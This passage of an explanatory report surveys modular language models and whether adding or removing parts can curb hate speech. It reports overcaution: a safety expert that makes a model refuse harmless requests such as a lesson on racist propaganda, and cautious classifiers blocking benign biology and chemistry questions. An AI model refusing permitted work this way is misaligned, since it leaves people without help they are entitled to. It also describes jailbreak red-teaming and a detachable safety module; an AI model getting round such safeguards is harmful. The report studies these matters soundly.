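| 1.3 billion | 17.0 | 12.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 |

At the largest size, perplexity on the new domains fell from 17.0 to 12.5, a drop in loss of 0.31 nats per token. The smallest model with 16 experts also predicted the new domains better than the largest model with eight, so an hour of training on relevant text helped more than a tenfold increase in size.

For comparison, the researchers continued training an ordinary dense model on one new domain at a time. It improved on the new domain but got steadily worse at the original eight. They show this decline in graphs rather than a table, so its size is hard to compare with the gains above. The new DEMix experts did better than the retrained dense model on Covid-19 papers and about as well on old books, although an added expert makes up only about 10% of a DEMix model's parameters.

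Gururangan and colleagues write that forgetting is impossible in DEMix because the original parameters never change. The model's predictions for old text can still change, because a new expert takes some of the weight when the model averages its experts. In this case the change helped slightly, lowering perplexity on medical papers, news articles and Reddit comments by about 2%.

A developer could use the same method to add an expert trained on posts from a newly discovered hateful forum. A modest collection of posts might be enough, since the smallest of the new domains had about a million words of training text. The new expert would make the model better at predicting the forum's posts, which could help a moderation tool recognise the forum's slang but wouldn't make a chatbot less hateful.

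The added experts also make the model slower to use. Going from eight experts to 16 roughly doubles the computation, because DEMix runs all of them.

### Growing a collection to 64 experts

Li and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger scale with Branch-Train-Merge, in which every expert is a complete language model. They started with DEMix's eight domains and added 56 more in three batches, including gaming forums, patents, film reviews and 13 kinds of computer code. Each new expert started from a weighted average of existing ones, which makes exact removal harder later. Experts in the first two of these batches then trained for 40 GPU hours each, and those in the last batch trained for 20.

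The whole collection took 2,565 GPU hours to train. It predicted text about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters that trained on all 64 domains for 6,144 GPU hours, or 2.4 times as many (the paper rounds this to 2.5). This was true on both the training domains and 16 domains that neither system had trained on.

Part of the advantage came from avoiding interference between domains. Dense models performed worse on each domain, on average, when trained on more domains. In Branch-Train-Merge, adding a domain left the older experts unchanged, and performance on their domains never declined.

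These savings apply to training, but a widely used model also needs a great deal of computation after release. The 64 experts have 350 million parameters each, 22.4 billion in total. Running all of them for every token would use 17 times as many parameters as running the dense model.

Most of the experts get almost no weight on a given text, so a developer can leave them out. On tweets about Covid-19, for instance, the Twitter expert had a weight of 0.48 and an expert trained on news from 2021 had 0.29. The eight most relevant experts performed almost as well as all 64. Running those eight still uses 2.8 billion parameters per token, about twice as many as the dense model, and the developer has to keep the other 56 in storage.

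### A router that can use a new expert

Running a few experts instead of all of them requires a router, and an ordinary trained router has no setting for an expert that didn't exist when it learned. Gritsch, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Nexus*, addressed this by calculating each expert's router entry from the text it trained on:

router entry = P(average embedding of the expert's training text)

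An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's content. P, a small network trained with the rest of the model, supplies an entry for each expert. The router compares each token with these entries and picks the expert whose entry is closest. When a developer adds a domain, P immediately supplies an entry for its expert.

The researchers first combined several experts into one model, deliberately leaving out computer code. The starting model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, scored 8.4 on programming tests, but the combined model scored only 2.7, so it had lost most of the starting model's coding ability. The researchers then trained a separate code expert on 8 billion tokens, inserted it, and fine-tuned the combined model on up to 1 billion more tokens, half of them code.

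This brought the programming score back to about the starting model's level, well below the 14.3 that the code expert scored alone. The average score on general tests fell by 1.9%, from 50.6 to about 49.6, but the code expert alone scored only 42.1. The Nexus model was therefore reasonably good at both, though not the best at either. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 18.8% higher on code than a model with an ordinary router.

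In Nexus, unlike DEMix, adding an expert changes the shared parameters:

new shared parameters = (1 − λ) × old shared parameters + λ × the new expert's, with λ = 1/(*n* + 1)

Here *n* is the number of experts already in the model. If there are four, a fifth of each shared parameter comes from the new expert. Fine-tuning then changes the result, so deleting the expert afterwards would not restore the old model.

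Nexus needs less computation to run than a growing DEMix model. Each token uses one expert that is always on and one that the router chooses, so the original combined model uses 4.3 billion of its 9.1 billion parameters per token. Adding experts increases the memory the model needs but hardly changes the computation per token.

### When the original model is frozen

Another way to protect old abilities is to freeze the whole original model and add larger parts beside it. Schafhalter, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Multi-Domain Adaptation of Language Models Using Modular Experts*, did this with a model of 1.58 billion parameters. They trained one expert on mathematics and another on code, each made up of six full transformer layers. At three points in the model, a gate combines the results:

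output = α₀ × original layers + α₁ × mathematics expert + α₂ × code expert

The gate sets the three weights for each token, and they add up to 1. The researchers first trained the experts separately, then trained them together with the gate on a mixture of both subjects.

They compared this method, called MoDE, with fine-tuning the whole model and training a small adapter. The table gives the percentage of tokens each version predicted correctly. The English test used literary texts to check how much general ability remained.

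| Method | Total parameters | Mathematics | Code | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model fine-tuned | 1.583 billion | 77.18 | 67.89 | 47.95 |
| Adapter | 1.585 billion | 75.79 | 65.71 | 49.05 |
| MoDE, two experts | 2.376 billion | 77.47 | 67.83 | 49.50 |

MoDE kept slightly more of its English ability than full fine-tuning did, by 1.55 points, and learned the new subjects about equally well. The comparison leaves out the original model, so it doesn't show how much English ability each method lost. MoDE also has 50% more parameters than the original model and runs all of them for every token.

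A frozen model can still perform badly while a new part is attached. Schafhalter and colleagues froze a model's original parameters and trained adapters of different widths on code. English accuracy was 48.76% with an adapter of width 8 and 32.27% with a width of 2,048, an extreme setting. Detaching the adapter would restore the original model, but a developer who wants to use the two together has to test whether the model keeps its old abilities.

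Small adapters learned code better than MoDE from up to about 1,000 examples, but MoDE did better with more. A developer with a few hundred examples of a new kind of abuse would therefore probably get better results from a small adapter than from a large expert.

### Updating a chatbot one part at a time

In April 2026, Morrison and colleagues published the experiment closest to how companies build chatbots. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions and hold conversations. They froze its feedforward layers as one expert and added others for mathematics, code, software tools and safety. The table shows scores out of 100 as the model grew.

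| Latest expert added | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Mathematics | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 | 21.0 | 69.5 |
| Code | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 | 19.9 | 72.4 |
| Tool use | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 | 45.8 | 74.9 |
| Safety | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |

Each expert greatly improved the model's performance in its own subject and did little harm to the experts added before it. The original model's chat score fell by about ten points, while its knowledge and reasoning scores hardly changed. Retraining the whole model on all the new data reduced the chat score less, to between 43 and 44. The researchers write in their summary that their method causes "no degradation to existing domains", which is fair for the added experts but not for chat.

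The frozen expert alone couldn't prevent this loss. The attention layers in the finished model are averages of copies that changed during training, and the router sends some of each conversation to the new experts. Either could have damaged the model's chat ability, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

When Morrison and colleagues replaced their code expert with one given newer data and more training, the code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9, and no other category changed by as much as two points. Upgrading the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13 points, with similarly small changes elsewhere. A developer could therefore update one ability without repeating the work on the others, though the router would need brief retraining on examples from every domain.

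The saving grows with the number of updates. If a developer adds four domains one at a time and retrains on all the domains so far after each addition, that takes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 domains' worth of training. Training only the new expert each time takes four domains' worth. For *k* domains, the totals are *k*(*k* + 1)/2 and *k*, respectively.

The modular model scored 49.1 overall. A model retrained on all the instruction data and practice problems scored 47.8, and one that also repeated an earlier stage of training on large bodies of text scored 50.5. The modular model was therefore only 1.4 points behind the most thorough retraining, but it takes a lot of computation to run. With four of the five experts active for each token, it did nearly as well as with all five. With three, its mathematics score fell from 55.1 to 19.5.

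### Adding a part that refuses

A developer could also respond to hate speech by adding a part like the safety expert, which would decline abusive requests, instead of removing a part that can fulfil them. The safety expert is relatively quick to produce because Morrison and colleagues trained it only by fine-tuning on example conversations, whereas the mathematics and code experts first needed training on large bodies of text.

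With the safety expert added, the model's score on a collection of prompts designed to defeat its safeguards rose from 72 to 97. It also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that only looked dangerous, and its score for answering these fell from 98.8 to 88.0. For example, it might refuse to help with a lesson on racist propaganda.

This suppresses unwanted behaviour rather than removing it. The danger is that somebody switches off the safety expert, and without it the model's safety score was 74.9. The usual worry about a detachable part, such as a toxic module, is that somebody will switch it on.

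### Classifiers around an unchanged model

Commercial chatbots are often modular in a different sense, in that the language model is one of several separate programs. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Xu and colleagues, 2020) studied an older design in which one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the chatbot's reply. If either finds a problem, the system gives a stock answer or changes the subject. The developer can replace a classifier without altering the language model, so the system is easy to change even if the model is densely trained.

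Anthropic used a more elaborate version when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities). When a classifier detects such a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system tells the user. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions never involved Opus 4.8. Anthropic's help page describes the same arrangement for the later Fable 5.1.

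Anthropic's classifiers choose between two complete models, unlike the router in a mixture of experts, which chooses among parts of one model. Fable 5 still has all its knowledge of hacking and viruses when Opus answers in its place.

Anthropic also sells access to that knowledge. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic initially offered it to organisations that defend computer systems. The company also planned to give some biologists a version with the biology safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. GRAM is intended to allow similar combinations by switching modules on or off inside one model. Anthropic can already provide them by switching classifiers on or off, as long as it runs the model itself.

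Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to be cautious, so they sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus, including many harmless ones. Anthropic expected fewer false alarms as testing continued, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that some users had complained about the company's earlier filters blocking harmless requests.

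Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours attacking the system in search of a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably defeat its safeguards, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic began keeping customers' conversations with these models for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks and reduce false alarms. A company can use such records to update a classifier for a problem nobody foresaw when the main model was in training.

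The three areas do not include hate speech, and sending requests for it to a weaker model would be a poor remedy. The weaker model is safer for cybersecurity because it is worse at finding and exploiting software flaws, but writing an insult takes much less ability. A system for hate speech would need to refuse these requests or send them to a model trained to respond well.

### Apple's adapters

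Apple has offered developers something closer to the modular models in the experiments. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters that runs on Apple's devices and a larger mixture-of-experts model that runs on its servers.

App developers could train adapters for the smaller model. According to Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, each adapter takes up about 160 MB, and teaching the model a basic task takes roughly 100 to 1,000 examples. Several apps can share the base model, and each can load its own adapter. One reason Apple gives for training an adapter is to make the model follow a particular style, format or policy. Apple also tells developers to test every adapter for safety.

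Developers had to train a separate adapter for each version of the base model. An adapter changes a layer's calculation from *Wx* to

*Wx* + *BAx*

where *W* is a table of the base model's parameters, *B* and *A* are the adapter's two thin tables, and *x* is the layer's input. Training adjusts *B* and *A* to correct the results of one particular *W*. If Apple replaces *W*, the old correction may no longer suit it, and *x* will also be different because the earlier layers have changed.

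Apple warns that adapters are unsuitable for some purposes because they need retraining for system updates, and recommends first trying better prompts or giving the model access to outside tools. The last version of its adapter training toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked about an update in the thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* on Apple's forum, the reply was "we're no longer supporting adapters as of OS 27". This applies to outside developers' adapters, and Apple may still use its own.

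The experimental model of Morrison and colleagues has the same weakness, since upgrading its base model means retraining every expert. Adding a part can therefore be quick while the base model stays the same, but when a better one arrives, a developer would have to retrain all the existing parts or keep using the outdated model.

### Whether companies remove modules to reduce hate speech

The documents from Apple and Anthropic do not describe either company removing a trained module to reduce hate speech. Apple's adapters add skills to a base model, and Anthropic's classifiers control which model answers. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it had not used GRAM in any production model, which suggests that it does not yet remove knowledge this way.

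No confirmed example from another large provider has turned up either, but that is weak evidence about what OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft do, because a company could use removable modules without announcing it. Documents from Apple and Anthropic are also not enough to establish what the others do.

A company that runs its own model has practical reasons to prefer classifiers. It can train them after discovering a problem, adjust how much they block, and switch them off for customers who need the blocked ability. It would have to plan a removable module before training the model. The case for classifiers is weaker when a company publishes a model's parameters, because users can then run the model without them.
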